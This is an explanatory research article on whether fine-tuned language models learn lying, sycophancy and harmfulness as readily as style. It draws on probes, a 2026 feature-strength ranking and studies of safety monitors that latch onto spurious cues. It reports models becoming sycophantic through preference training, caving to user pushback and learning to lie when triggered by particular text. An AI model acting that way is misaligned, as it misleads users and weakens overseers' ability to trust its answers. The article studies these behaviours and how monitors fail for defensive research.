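# Whether language models learn sycophancy, lying and harmfulness from fine-tuning data as readily as they learn style

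## What it means to learn a feature from fine-tuning data

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. During pre-training, it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning then trains it further on a smaller, chosen dataset to teach it a task or a way of responding, such as answering questions, refusing dangerous requests or sorting complaints from praise. Supervised fine-tuning uses prompts paired with the replies that developers want. Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, with the better one marked, and methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO) make the better reply more probable relative to the worse one.

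A feature is a property that a text can have or lack. A single reply may be short, polite, in English and wrong. If two features always occur together in the fine-tuning data, the data cannot show which of them matters, and the model tends to learn one and ignore the other. This is a concern for AI safety because developers often want a model to learn about lying, or about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth), from examples that also share a tone, layout or origin. An August 2026 ranking of 37 features put lying, sycophancy, harmfulness and AI self-reference among the weakest, far below language or spelling style. How much this ranking matters depends on what it means to "learn" a feature.

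### Activations, probes and log-odds

As a model processes a text, each layer of the network turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple linear classifier that multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds up the products and uses the total to assign the text to one of two classes. Training a probe changes only the probe's weights, not the model's. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) says that researchers first used probes to find out what information they could extract from a frozen model, and that others then used them to monitor for high-stakes conversations and deceptive intent. *Undercurrent* (2026) mentions probes for whether a model treats a statement as true, and for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a particular trigger. Probes need little extra compute, since the model computes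 the activations anyway. The alternative is to fine-tune the whole model as a classifier, so that it reads a passage and answers with a label such as X or Y.

Either kind of classifier gives a degree of confidence along with its answer, usually measured in log-odds. If the classifier assigns probability p to X, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, in units called nats. At zero nats, the classifier gives X and Y equal probability. Three nats are odds of about 20 to 1 in favour of X, 8 nats are about 3,000 to 1, and negative values favour Y. The scale is most useful near certainty, where it separates probabilities that look almost alike. For example, 99% is 4.6 nats and 99.97% is about 8.

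### Two rules that fit the same labels

Suppose a developer wants a classifier that separates code from prose. They label the code X and the prose Y, but don't notice that all the code has Spanish comments and variable names, while all the prose is in English. The rules "X if it is code" and "X if it is Spanish" both fit every training example, so nothing in the labels favours the rule the developer intended. The link between Spanish and the label X is a spurious correlation because it holds in the training data but not in general.

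Only texts on which the two rules disagree can show which one the model has learned. These texts form two conflict cells, Spanish prose and English code.

| | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|
| Code | training examples, label X | conflict cell |
| Prose | conflict cell | training examples, label Y |

When researchers ran this experiment in 2026, the fine-tuned model grouped the text by language, putting Spanish prose with the code and English code with the prose.

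Such data also occurs naturally. In *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that several topics in standard collections of online reviews appeared mostly with one sentiment. In Yelp reviews, for instance, texts about food were mostly positive. Models fine-tuned on these collections learned some of these associations. The paper illustrates this with a classifier that labels a complaint about a "Thai steak" as positive because it is about food, even if those two words never occurred in training. A model can therefore use a concept as a shortcut, as well as a particular word, so deleting suspicious words from the data will not reliably remove the shortcut.

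### Safety features and style features

Several features matter most for safety here. A text contains a lie if it asserts at least one clearly false claim as fact, whether or not the writer meant to deceive. Advice is harmful if following it would probably cause real damage, such as to someone's health, money or legal position. A reply is a refusal if it declines or deflects without giving the help the user asked for. A text contains AI self-reference if a first-person writer mentions being an AI or a machine.

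The fifth case is a sycophantic reply, which agrees with a user's mistaken claim and never corrects it. In everyday usage, sycophancy also includes flattery. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes sycophantic agreement from sycophantic praise. It defines agreement as sycophantic when y = c and c ≠ y*, where c is the user's claim, y is the model's answer and y* is the truth. For example, if a user claims that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model confirms it, the reply is sycophantic agreement, with or without a compliment.

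Style features concern how a text is written: its language, capital letters, spelling, layout, a confident or hedged tone, emotional or neutral wording. A reader can usually establish them from the text alone, without knowing whether any of it is true. To recognise a lie the reader needs the facts, and to recognise sycophancy the reader needs the facts and the user's claim. (AI self-reference is an odd member of the safety group, since a single phrase is enough to establish it.)

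The line between style and substance is not always clear. Suppose a user wants help with a school talk and mentions in passing that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. The model replies warmly and improves the talk but leaves the error alone, which one could call good manners. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes three conditions for sycophancy: the user expresses a belief or preference, the reply shifts towards it, and the shift damages "epistemic integrity", meaning truth, evidence and due correction. Politeness alone does not count as a shift, but leaving out a correction can. By that rule, the reply about the Great Wall is probably sycophantic because it omits the correction, even though every sentence in it might suit a user who had made no mistake.

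People find this hard to judge as well. Three annotators applied Li and colleagues' rule to 48 items. Their agreement was 0.67 on the final verdict, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, but only 0.46 on whether the user had expressed a belief or preference at all. Any dataset labeled for sycophancy is likely to contain some of this disagreement.

Training a model to change its style can also change the substance of its answers. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that when users stated false beliefs, models trained to sound warm had error rates 11 percentage points higher than the original models. Their error rates were also 6.8 points higher on the plain questions, so part of the difference is a general loss of accuracy, but the rest looks like agreement with users that came with the warm tone.

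### Three senses of "learned"

A model has learned sycophancy as a cue if it can use it to tell sycophantic replies from honest ones, even when tone and length suggest the wrong answer. It can do this without being sycophantic itself. The safest training data for learning the cue varies only sycophancy and holds everything else constant. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) came close to that in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, when they looked for a pattern in the activations that corresponds to sycophancy. They took 450 prompts in which a user gives a short biography and an opinion, then asks the model to choose between two answers. They completed each prompt twice with a single letter, once with the answer that agrees with the user and once with the other. Only the letter differs within a pair, so there is very little difference in style that a model could use to tell the two apart. Few datasets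 of real conversations are so well controlled.

A feature can also become a condition, so that its presence in the prompt determines whether a trained behaviour appears. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 2B Instruct, a small Google model, on arithmetic problems in which the user proposes a solution. The training reply praises the user, confirms the solution and then works through the problem. Because the user is right in every example, the data fit "confirm if the solution is correct" and "confirm if the user offers a solution" equally well, and the fine-tuned model went on to confirm wrong solutions too. Large commercial models have similar faults. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found one that answers "Is 5+8=13?" with a rebuttal, apparently because something in the form of the question triggers it.

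Finally, a model may adopt the behaviour, so that its own replies become more sycophantic in ordinary use. Emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples leads to broadly harmful behaviour, is an example. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) followed the openly released model OLMo 3 7B through its training. They asked it 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, told it that it was wrong, and counted how often it switched to a wrong answer. It did so 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after preference training with DPO.

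Yang and colleagues found that most of the growth in sycophancy came earlier. In three open models, supervised fine-tuning had already brought sycophancy to at least 85% of its final level on each of three tests. Both teams examined OLMo 3 7B, and their results seem to differ because they measured sycophancy differently. Yang and colleagues' pushback test used maths and medical questions with four increasingly insistent rebuttals, and the model gave way in about 60% of cases before preference training began.

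A feature that a classifier barely uses can still strongly affect how a model writes, because features compete when a classifier is trained. The classifier predicts one label for each text, and once it can do so from language or tone, the training error shrinks and little remains to make it learn other features. A model learning to write replies does not have to choose between features in this way. Training makes the whole reply more probable, including its tone and its agreement with the user, so the model can learn both.

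A model can also learn sycophancy from examples that nobody would recognise as sycophantic. Blank and colleagues ran a text search on the roughly 260,000 preference pairs behind the jump from 12% to 32%. They found only 11 examples in which a user corrects a fact, and none of them showed sycophantic agreement. In almost half of the pairs, however, a large model (Qwen3-32B) had written the better reply and a very small one (Qwen3-0.6B) the worse, and the large model gives in to pushback 22.5 times as often. DPO trains on the difference between the two replies, so the student moves towards the large model's habits, including giving in to pushback, even though no single pair displays it. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, compared with 0.6% when the labels were swapped so that the small model's replies counted as better. Blank and colleagues also used a probe to pick out the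 examples most responsible for sycophancy, but removing as many as 60,000 of them had only a weak effect. A classifier that read the pairs one by one would have found almost no evidence of sycophancy. The finding covers one form of sycophancy in models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, but it shows that a model can acquire the behaviour even when it ranks low as a cue.

### The wrong cue and the wrong condition

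To build a monitor that flags sycophantic replies, a developer might collect examples from a model's own conversations. Suppose this model is sycophantic exactly when users seek validation, perhaps because earlier training rewarded agreement in those conversations. Then every sycophantic example, and no honest one, involves a user seeking validation, so "the user seeks validation" fits the labels as well as "the reply is sycophantic" does.

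A monitor that learned the user's wording would fail in both conflict cells. It would flag an honest correction to an anxious user and pass a sycophantic reply to a user who states an error flatly. Its makers might not notice, because it would score perfectly on a test set from the same conversations.

The link between validation-seeking and sycophancy is realistic, but looser than this. *SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) tested nine open-weight models on the same situations in eight different wordings. Adding a line in which the user asks for reassurance raised the rate of sycophantic answers by about 22 percentage points on a set of unsupported statements, and by about 15 points on posts by people whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong. Even with neutral wording, one of the models, Llama-3.2-3B, agreed with half of the unsupported statements. A real collection of examples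 would therefore contain some exceptions, unless the developer's way of searching for sycophancy happened to leave them out.

The other worry is that the model itself may learn too narrow a rule. If the developer uses the same conversations to train away the sycophancy, and writes an honest correction for each validation-seeking user, the model may learn to correct errors whoever makes them. Or it may learn to correct only users who ask for reassurance, which fits the new data just as well, and it could then still agree with a confident user who is wrong. A monitor trained on the same conversations would look for requests for reassurance, so it would miss those replies too.

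## Why lying and sycophancy are weak cues

The August 2026 ranking comes from *Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, a study that set features against each other in pairs. In each contest, the researchers trained a probe or fine-tuned a model on texts in which two features always occurred together, then used the conflict cells to see which feature it followed. The results give each feature a number, its strength, and the feature with the higher strength usually wins. Lying and sycophancy rank far below language and leetspeak (spelling with digits in place of some letters). Lying may rank low because it changes the model's activations very little, because it takes up only a small part of a text, or because a small model lacks the knowledge to detect it.

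### Small footprints in the activations

Averaging a model's activations over all the tokens in a passage gives a single list of numbers, or vector, for that passage. Subtracting the average vector for passages without a certain feature from the average for passages with it gives another vector, whose length is the feature's activation footprint.

Let a be this vector for feature A and b the vector for feature B, and assume that the effects of the two features add up. Measured from the centre of all the texts, having A moves a text by a/2 and lacking it moves the text by −a/2, and likewise for B. The training data contain only texts with both features (label X), centred on (a + b)/2, and texts with neither (label Y), centred on −(a + b)/2. The simplest probe subtracts the second centre from the first to get its weights, a + b, and a positive score means X.

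In one conflict cell, the texts have A but not B, so they lie at (a − b)/2. Their score is

(a + b) · (a − b)/2 = (|a|² − |b|²)/2,

where |a| is the length of a. The products of a with b cancel, so it doesn't matter whether the two features overlap. If A has the larger footprint, the score is positive and the probe answers X. Texts with B but not A get the same score with a minus sign, so the probe answers Y. In both cells it follows A.

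In an example with invented numbers, activations have only two dimensions. Being in Spanish adds a = (4, 1) and lying adds b = (1, 2). If a developer trains a probe to separate Spanish lies from accurate English, it points along a + b = (5, 3).

| Text | Position | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish lie (training) | (2.5, 1.5) | 17 | X |
| Accurate English (training) | (−2.5, −1.5) | −17 | Y |
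| Accurate Spanish (conflict cell) | (1.5, −0.5) | 6 | X |
| English lie (conflict cell) | (−1.5, 0.5) | −6 | Y |

The probe sorts the training texts correctly but classifies the accurate Spanish text as a lie and misses the English lie. The formula gives the same score, 6, which is half the difference between |a|² = 17 and |b|² = 5. If lying moved the activations twice as far, to (2, 4), |b|² would be 20 and the accurate Spanish text would score −1.5, so the probe would track lying.

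This result is exact for a probe that assigns each text to the nearer of the two training centres. It is approximate for the probes behind the ranking, which use logistic regression with a strong penalty on large weights. The score is one term for A minus one term for B, which is why a single number per feature works so well for probes. The result also predicts that reversing the pairing, so that Spanish goes with accuracy and English with lies, will not change which feature the probe follows. In the experiments, reversal almost never changed the outcome for probes, though it sometimes did for fine-tuned classifiers.

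The probes' measured strengths also closely match the footprints, even for odd features such as text in capitals or a random string planted once in each passage. So lying and sycophancy are weak cues for probes because they barely change the average activations.

A model can hold information about a feature that accounts for little of the variation in its activations. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small network to report two unrelated features of a list of ones and zeros. The easy feature was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The network learned both perfectly. In a similar experiment in *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variation in the network's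 last internal layer and the hard one for only about 5%. Shifting the activations along the hard feature's direction still flipped the network's answers about that feature and left its other answers unchanged.

The 2024 experiments then tested a setup close to that of a safety probe. The researchers trained new classifiers on the network's activations, using a label that both features predicted. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one, although the network had learned both well.

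For the same reason, a developer cannot predict a probe's behavior in a conflict cell from its accuracy at detecting lies in a well-controlled dataset. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of two probes on a speech model, one that identifies the speaker and one that identifies the sounds of the words. Their accuracies do not show which feature accounts for more of the activations. Probes trained on real data can also rely on unintended features. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), researchers trained probes to grade language learners' proficiency from their writing. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the true grades and 0 is chance, the probes averaged 0.587 on texts like those in training and 0.379 on texts from elsewhere. The researchers concluded that the probes tended to rely on language and topic.

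### How much of the text a feature covers

Lying may have such a small footprint because it affects only a small part of the text. Leetspeak changes nearly every word, while a lie may take up one sentence in an otherwise accurate passage. A feature that affects one token in ten moves the average a tenth as far as one that affects every token. Because a probe's score depends on the square of the footprint, the feature's strength falls to a hundredth.

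There is good evidence that information about truth is concentrated in a few tokens of a text. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) let models with 7 and 8 billion parameters answer questions freely and trained probes to tell correct answers from wrong ones. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the probes worked best at "Hartford". On trivia questions, a probe on Mistral 7B Instruct scored 0.71 at the last token and 0.85 at the answer (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). On maths, the score rose from 0.74 to 0.92. The gain was smaller for Llama 3 8B Instruct on trivia, from 0.81 to 0.83. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar case for looking at the point where a statement is completed, rather than at a fixed position such as the final full stop. An average over the whole passage mixes these few informative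 tokens with many others.

Lying can remain a weak cue even when a passage is full of lies, which suggests that dilution is not the main problem. The study behind the ranking tested this by making the losing feature much more intense for the 33 features that can vary in intensity. One passage, written in a flat tone, consists entirely of false sentences, including claims that underground clockwork engines drive the tides and that Emperor Neptune VII installed them in 1812. A classifier trained on texts in which lying always went with emotional language still put this passage in the unemotional class, at 5.6 nats, or odds of about 270 to 1.

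Across all these features, greater intensity shifted probes by an average of 0.22 nats and changed the winner in one of 663 contests between two features. This is a tiny shift, since decisive contests are often won by 5 to 20 nats. Fine-tuned classifiers shifted more, by 3.7 nats on average. Their shift was largest, at 6.7 nats, where the two features had been almost equally strong, and 58% of these near-ties flipped. Retraining on unchanged data also flips some near-ties, so greater intensity may not have caused all of these flips. Where one feature had a clear lead, the shift averaged 2.2 nats, which was not enough to change the winner.

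Dilution therefore explains little of why lying is a weak cue for probes. Adding more false statements will not help much if they hardly move the average activation in any consistent direction, which could happen if different lies move the activations in different directions. Orgad and colleagues found that their probes carried over only between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts, and concluded that models encode several distinct notions of truth. If a false claim about bones and a false claim about tides produce unrelated shifts, the average shift over many lies will be smaller than the shift from any one of them. For ten shifts of equal length at right angles to one another, the squared length of the average is a tenth of the squared length of a single shift.

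Lampinen and colleagues saw a related effect in 2024. A network can compute a complicated feature in several ways, each leaving a different pattern in the activations, and this accounted for part of the gap between the hard feature and the easy one. The same effect may explain why lying changes the activations so little, but this is still a conjecture. If it is correct, lying should be a stronger cue in a dataset where all the lies concern the same kind of fact.

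### Why fine-tuned classifiers behave differently

A feature can cover very little text and still be a strong cue for a fine-tuned classifier. The 37 features include an ordinary word ("walnut"), an invented word ("vornetic") and a random string of characters. The researchers planted each of these once in a passage. They barely affect the passage's average activations, but fine-tuned classifiers follow them far more readily than such a small effect would suggest.

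Overall, the strengths for probes and for fine-tuned classifiers have a Spearman correlation of 0.63, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.87 with an earlier set of 21 features. The researchers attribute the drop to the planted marks and safety features they added later, on which the two methods disagree most.

Before fine-tuning, activations at the last token of the classification prompt, where the model is about to answer X or Y, are a better guide to what it will learn than activations averaged over the passage. The size of a feature's footprint at this decision token correlates at 0.85 with its strength for fine-tuning, compared with 0.63 for the footprint in the passage average. Probes of three other models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. At the decision token, they reproduced the fine-tuning ranking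 of the main test model, Qwen3-1.7B, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.89, compared with 0.65 to 0.71 for passage averages.

A likely reason is attention, which lets a language model draw on earlier tokens when it processes a later one. The decision token can pick up one odd word from a long passage without averaging it with everything else. Fine-tuning can also strengthen the link between the decision token and that word, whereas a probe uses the model's activations unchanged. The researchers suggested this explanation but did not establish the cause.

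AI self-reference is a much weaker cue than a planted word, even though a phrase such as "as an AI" is about as short and just as easy to see, so attention alone does not explain its low rank. One difference is that the planted word is the same in every passage, while writers can mention being a machine in many ways. A classifier can learn to detect one exact string more easily than a family of phrases, though no experiment has isolated this effect among the 37 features.

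Differences in vocabulary seem to affect which feature wins in general. A simple predictor that used only the words in the passages scored about 0.67 at picking the winning feature, where guessing would score 0.5. Much of this advantage comes from features such as language and code, which change most of the words in a text. By contrast, accurate and false accounts of the human skeleton can use almost the same words.

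### What the model has to know

Recognising lies and sycophancy requires knowledge of the facts. The main experiments used a model with 1.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so it may miss many of the lies. A direct test of this hypothesis would compare lies about facts that the model can state correctly with lies about facts that it cannot.

Missing knowledge may make lying and sycophancy weaker cues, but it can't be the only reason that safety features rank low. Safety features were stronger cues in a larger model, with 27 billion parameters, as one would expect if knowledge were the obstacle, though the gain was large only for harmfulness. But the classifier still followed the tone of a passage claiming that an emperor installed engines under the Atlantic, which takes little knowledge to doubt. AI self-reference is also a weak cue, even though recognizing it requires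 no factual knowledge.

A model can also encode a fact without using it. Some of the models that Orgad and colleagues examined repeatedly gave a wrong answer even though a probe could identify the right one from their activations. A classifier may likewise have access to information about a lie without relying on it.

Probes can pick up some abstract features well, which counts against the explanation that lying and sycophancy are weak cues simply because they are abstract. Argumentative structure, meaning whether a text argues for a position or describes a topic neutrally, is among the strongest cues in the middle layers, which tend to carry more abstract information than the early ones. It is weak in the early and final layers. Language is a fairly strong cue in the early layers, where representations tend to reflect the words themselves, but it drops sharply in the middle layers before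 becoming very strong at the end.

Lying, sycophancy and AI self-reference stay near the bottom at every depth, although harmfulness and refusal vary more in the middle layers. Abstractness alone therefore doesn't explain why lying is weak, because lying should then rise in the middle layers too. If a lie detector's training data contains a spurious correlation, a developer can't expect to fix the detector by moving the probe to another layer. Orgad and colleagues found that middle and later layers often gave the best results for detecting errors, but even if those layers hold the most information about truth, their activations may still change more in response to other features.

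### Older theories of shortcut learning

Researchers had studied this problem as "shortcut learning" for years before the ranking. They worked mostly on image models, which may, for example, rely on the background of a photograph. An early explanation was simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to prefer features with a simple relation to the label, sometimes even when a more complicated feature is more reliable.

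Another explanation is gradient starvation, the competition described earlier, in which a classifier that can already predict the labels has little error left to learn from. Training changes a classifier in proportion to that error. At the start, when the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 50%, the error is 0.5. Once it favours the correct label by 8 nats, the error is about 0.0003, and the example's effect on the classifier is roughly 1,500 times weaker. This explains why a small head start can determine which feature the classifier relies on, but it doesn't explain why one feature gets the head start rather than another.

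*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. In one experiment, each image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape was a clue to the label. When both clues were right 90% of the time, an image network relied more on the larger shape. When the larger shape was four times as big as the other, the network could prefer it even if it was the less reliable clue. In the August 2026 experiments, both features predict the training labels perfectly, so feature strength measures only availability.

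However, the theory and the new data seem to conflict on linear models. Hermann and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that a linear network is not biased towards the more available feature, but a network with ReLU, a common nonlinear element, is. The probes used for the ranking are linear, yet they are strongly biased towards features with large footprints.

The difference probably comes from the noise. To make a feature more available, Hermann and colleagues multiplied its values by a constant, which enlarged its random variation along with its signal. A linear classifier can undo that by giving the feature a smaller weight. A language model's activations also vary for many reasons unrelated to either feature, and a feature that changes the activations a lot is easier to detect against this background than one that changes them a little. Newer theory also suggests that variation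 matters. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analysed linear networks trained on data in which a shortcut works for most examples but not all. The networks learned the shortcut sooner, and it kept more influence over their output after training, as long as the examples within each group varied. When a small nonlinear network learned from groups with almost no variation, the groups' relative sizes no longer affected its decision boundary.

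Simplicity bias only partly explains the ranking. It accounts for language and leetspeak, but not for AI self-reference, which is simple but weak, or argumentative structure, which is complicated but strong in the middle layers. Lampinen and colleagues found a similar exception in 2024, when one type of image network (a ResNet) learned colour faster than shape even though shape took up more of its internal representation, at least when each image showed a single object.

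The closest forerunner of the ranking in language models is extractability, from Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*. They measured how many bits it takes to transmit a feature's labels to someone who has the texts and a classifier that learns as it goes. A feature that the classifier learns quickly takes few bits and is highly extractable. They then fine-tuned language models to recognise grammatical sentences in 20 datasets, each with a spurious feature such as sentence length or a particular word. The more extractable the intended feature was compared with the spurious one, the fewer counterexamples a model needed before it learned the right rule. The correlation between relative extractability and the number of counterexamples needed was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the intended feature was more extractable,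 models learned it even if the two features always occurred together.

The 2026 fine-tuning results are consistent with this, and the poor match with passage-averaged probes does not contradict it. Lovering and colleagues describe extractability as a probing measure, but they let the whole network change while measuring it. A single planted word can therefore be highly extractable and still barely change the original model's average activations.

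Extractability affects what a model does as well as how it classifies text. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 by reinforcement learning, in which a model is scored on the text it generates. The model had to continue film reviews in a positive tone if the prompt contained a target feature, and in a negative tone otherwise. A spurious feature of the prompt was correlated with the target, so the model could learn to rely on either. When training included no counterexamples, the model did better on prompts with only one of the two features if the target was relatively easy to extract. For harder targets, it needed training prompts that had the spurious feature without the target. With one fairly easy target, these had to make up 1% of the training data before the model handled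 such prompts well. The hardest target, which depended on counting spaces, required 50%.

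## How far the ranking can be trusted

The ranking summarises contests between 663 pairs of features. For each pair, the researchers measured how strongly, in nats, the trained classifier favoured feature A's label over feature B's in each conflict cell, and averaged the two cells. If d is this average, the strengths s are the numbers that bring

s(A) − s(B) ≈ d

as close to true as possible across all pairs. Chess ratings work in a similar way, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of a game.

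If formality beat hedging, hedging beat jargon and jargon beat formality, no set of strength scores could describe all three results. Such circles were rare. When A beat B and B beat C, A also beat C in 98.4% of cases for fine-tuned classifiers and 99.7% for probes. The researchers also left out one pair at a time, fitted the strengths to the rest and predicted the missing winner. They were right for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. Passage length, topic and layout were almost useless for predicting the winner (0.53 at best, where guessing scores 0.5), so they are unlikely to explain the results.

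The ranking therefore describes the main test model, Qwen3-1.7B, well on this collection of texts. It is less certain whether lying and sycophancy would stay near the bottom with other models, other kinds of training or other texts.

### Other models and prompt formats

The researchers repeated some of the contests on four more open models. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B are larger models from the same family as the main model, while Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B come from other developers. The rankings for probes correlated with the original at 0.98 to 0.99. The rankings for fine-tuned classifiers correlated at 0.92 for Qwen3-8B, 0.87 for OLMo, 0.86 for Llama and 0.82 for Qwen3-32B.

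In a list of 37 features, a rank correlation of 0.98, as in the probe results, means that a feature typically moves about two places. The fine-tuning results' 0.82 means about six. A single feature can move much further without lowering the correlation much, so the fine-tuning results leave room for one or two safety features to rank well above the bottom in another model, while the probe results leave little.

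Each model also ran only 100 of the 663 pairs, so an average feature took part in five or six contests. The study's write-up is inconsistent about whether this check covered all 37 features or only an earlier set of 21. If it covered only the 21, the correlations may include no safety features.

The chat-format check clearly covered all 37. In the main experiments, the model reads a passage as raw text, followed by a question about its category. For this check, the researchers put the passage and question in a user's message and trained the model to reply with the label. The same feature won as in the main experiments in 91 of 100 pairs, and most of the exceptions were near-ties or involved the planted random string, so the raw-text format is not responsible for the ranking. However, the model was still classifying a passage it had been shown, not judging its own side of a conversation.

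Other changes to the measurement also made little difference. The winners were largely the same when the labels were changed to M and N or to yes and no. They were also largely the same when the model answered in its own words or gave a numerical score instead of a letter. With examples in the prompt and no training, the ranking still correlated with the fine-tuning results at about 0.63, but this test covered only 32 pairs and the small model could barely do the task.

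### From labels to behaviour

Developers mostly fine-tune models to write replies, so the researchers also tested whether models rely on the same features when they learn a behaviour. They trained models to reply differently to two classes of text: cheerfully or gloomily, truthfully or dishonestly, sycophantically or candidly. Suppose a model learns to reply cheerfully to Spanish code and gloomily to English prose. If it then replies cheerfully to Spanish prose, its behaviour follows the language.

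The researchers compared each behaviour with the choice that a classifier had made between the same two features. If a proportion r of the model's replies follow the classifier's feature, the "inheritance margin" is

m = 2r − 1.

The margin is +1 if the behaviour always follows the same feature as the classifier, 0 if it does so half the time and −1 if it never does. For pairs in which one feature had a clear lead, the margin was +0.80, so about 90% of replies followed the classifier's feature. In every such pair, the behaviour followed that feature more often than the other. The margin was +0.80 with DPO and +0.81 with supervised fine-tuning.

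| Trained behaviour | Inheritance margin | Replies that follow the classifier's feature |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | +0.83 | about 92% |
| Caution | +0.60 | 80% |
| Disclosure | +0.56 | 78% |

Reward models, which score replies for use in further training, showed the same tendency. When the better replies in the training data also had a particular style, the reward model relied on the same style features that classifiers had relied on over competing features.

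When a model learns to lie in response to one class of text, the competing features are features of that text, and lying is the behaviour they trigger. The checks show that a strong feature can become the condition for lying or refusing. They don't show that lying is a weak condition, or that it is hard for models to learn. If anything, the models learned to be dishonest or sycophantic in response to particular text well enough for the researchers to measure when they did it.

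All the checks on behaviour, DPO and reward-model preferences used the earlier set of 21 features. The write-up doesn't list them, but it calls the planted marks and safety features "newer". The numbers fit this too. The researchers sort the 37 features into five groups:

- 4 surface features, such as code;
- 11 features of style and voice;
- 6 features of discourse, such as argumentative structure;
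- 7 features of content and behaviour, including all five safety features;
- 9 planted marks and mechanical changes, such as leetspeak.

The first three groups add up to exactly 21, and no other combination of whole groups does. The researchers therefore probably never used lying or sycophancy as a competing feature under DPO or in the tests of generated behaviour, though the earlier set may have included features they later dropped. One of their examples uses happy and sad moods, which are not among the 37. The results for the other features are a poor substitute, because the results from probes and fine-tuned classifiers already differ most for the planted marks and safety features.

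There is a theoretical reason to expect DPO to resemble a classifier here. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which the probability of a reply y to a prompt x is proportional to exp(θ · φ(x, y)). Here φ is a list of features of the prompt and reply, and θ gives each feature a weight. DPO uses only the difference in log-probability between the better and the worse reply, so everything the two replies share cancels out. What remains is

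θ_c · Δφ_c + θ_s · Δφ_s,

where Δφ is the difference between the two replies' features, c marks the core features on which the preference really depends, and s marks the spurious ones. DPO subtracts the original model's value for this difference, scales the result and passes it through a logistic function, much as an ordinary logistic classifier would.

Either term can therefore reduce the training error. If the better reply is always both more accurate and more formal, the model can fit the data by giving weight to formality alone. By this reasoning, a model trained with DPO could easily learn style rather than truthfulness, but the formula doesn't determine how a real network would divide the weight between them.

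*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) comes close to the missing experiment. It uses DPO to update a model's factual knowledge and treats style as the spurious feature. To stop the model learning the style, it uses pairs of replies that differ only in style, labelled so that the average difference in style cancels out. This method is useful only if the model would otherwise learn some of the style from DPO. To place lying in a DPO ranking, researchers would still have to train a model on pairs in which truth and a given style always coincide, then test it on prompts where they conflict.

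### Where one number per feature is not enough

The safety features' strengths changed most between the main model and the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6-27B, and harmfulness gained far more than the others. These gains were for classifiers fine-tuned on the same texts as before, and results for probes changed less overall. Naming the intended feature in the prompt also worked well at this size, even for lying.

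The two models differ in generation as well as size. Qwen3.6 is newer, so better training may account for part of the gain. Two models are also too few to establish a trend that extends to much larger commercial systems. Still, at least the low rank of harmfulness may be partly specific to small models.

The ranking can also depend on which way two traits are paired. A fine-tuned classifier learned mood when confident texts were happy and hedged texts sad, but it learned confidence when the pairing was reversed. Reversing the pairing also changed which trait was learned when sycophancy was paired with hedging or with remarks in parentheses.

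In one collection of conversations, honest replies might hedge their corrections with "perhaps" and "it seems" while sycophantic replies agree flatly. In another, the honest replies might be blunt and the sycophantic ones vague. A classifier could learn sycophancy from one collection and hedging from the other. So although sycophancy's overall strength is low, classifiers sometimes learn it instead of the competing feature. Such reversals were more common when the two features overlapped in the model's activations, but the researchers found no rule that predicted them.

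Near-ties are also unreliable. When two features were about equally strong, roughly 40% of the fine-tuning runs produced a classifier that gave almost every text the same label and so used neither feature. Such a classifier can get the same score as one that weighs both features equally. If it always answers X with 6 nats of confidence, it appears to follow A by 6 nats in one conflict cell and B by 6 nats in the other, so its average score is zero.

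This matters most at the bottom of the ranking, where the safety features are close together. The data support the claim that lying is a much weaker cue than language, but they provide much less evidence on whether lying is weaker than sycophancy.

Finally, each contest in the ranking has only two features, while real datasets contain many that occur together. When the researchers extended the design to six features at once, probes and fine-tuned classifiers agreed less, and how much less depended on which layer the probe read. Even if hedging and formality each beat sycophancy, a developer can't assume that the same strengths will predict what happens when all three occur with several other features.

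### The generated texts

The study's author is most concerned about how the passages were generated and checked, having read some of them but not examined them extensively. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, each on a given topic and with a given pair of features. Simple code added the planted marks, leetspeak and similar changes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then checked each passage for the two features separately.

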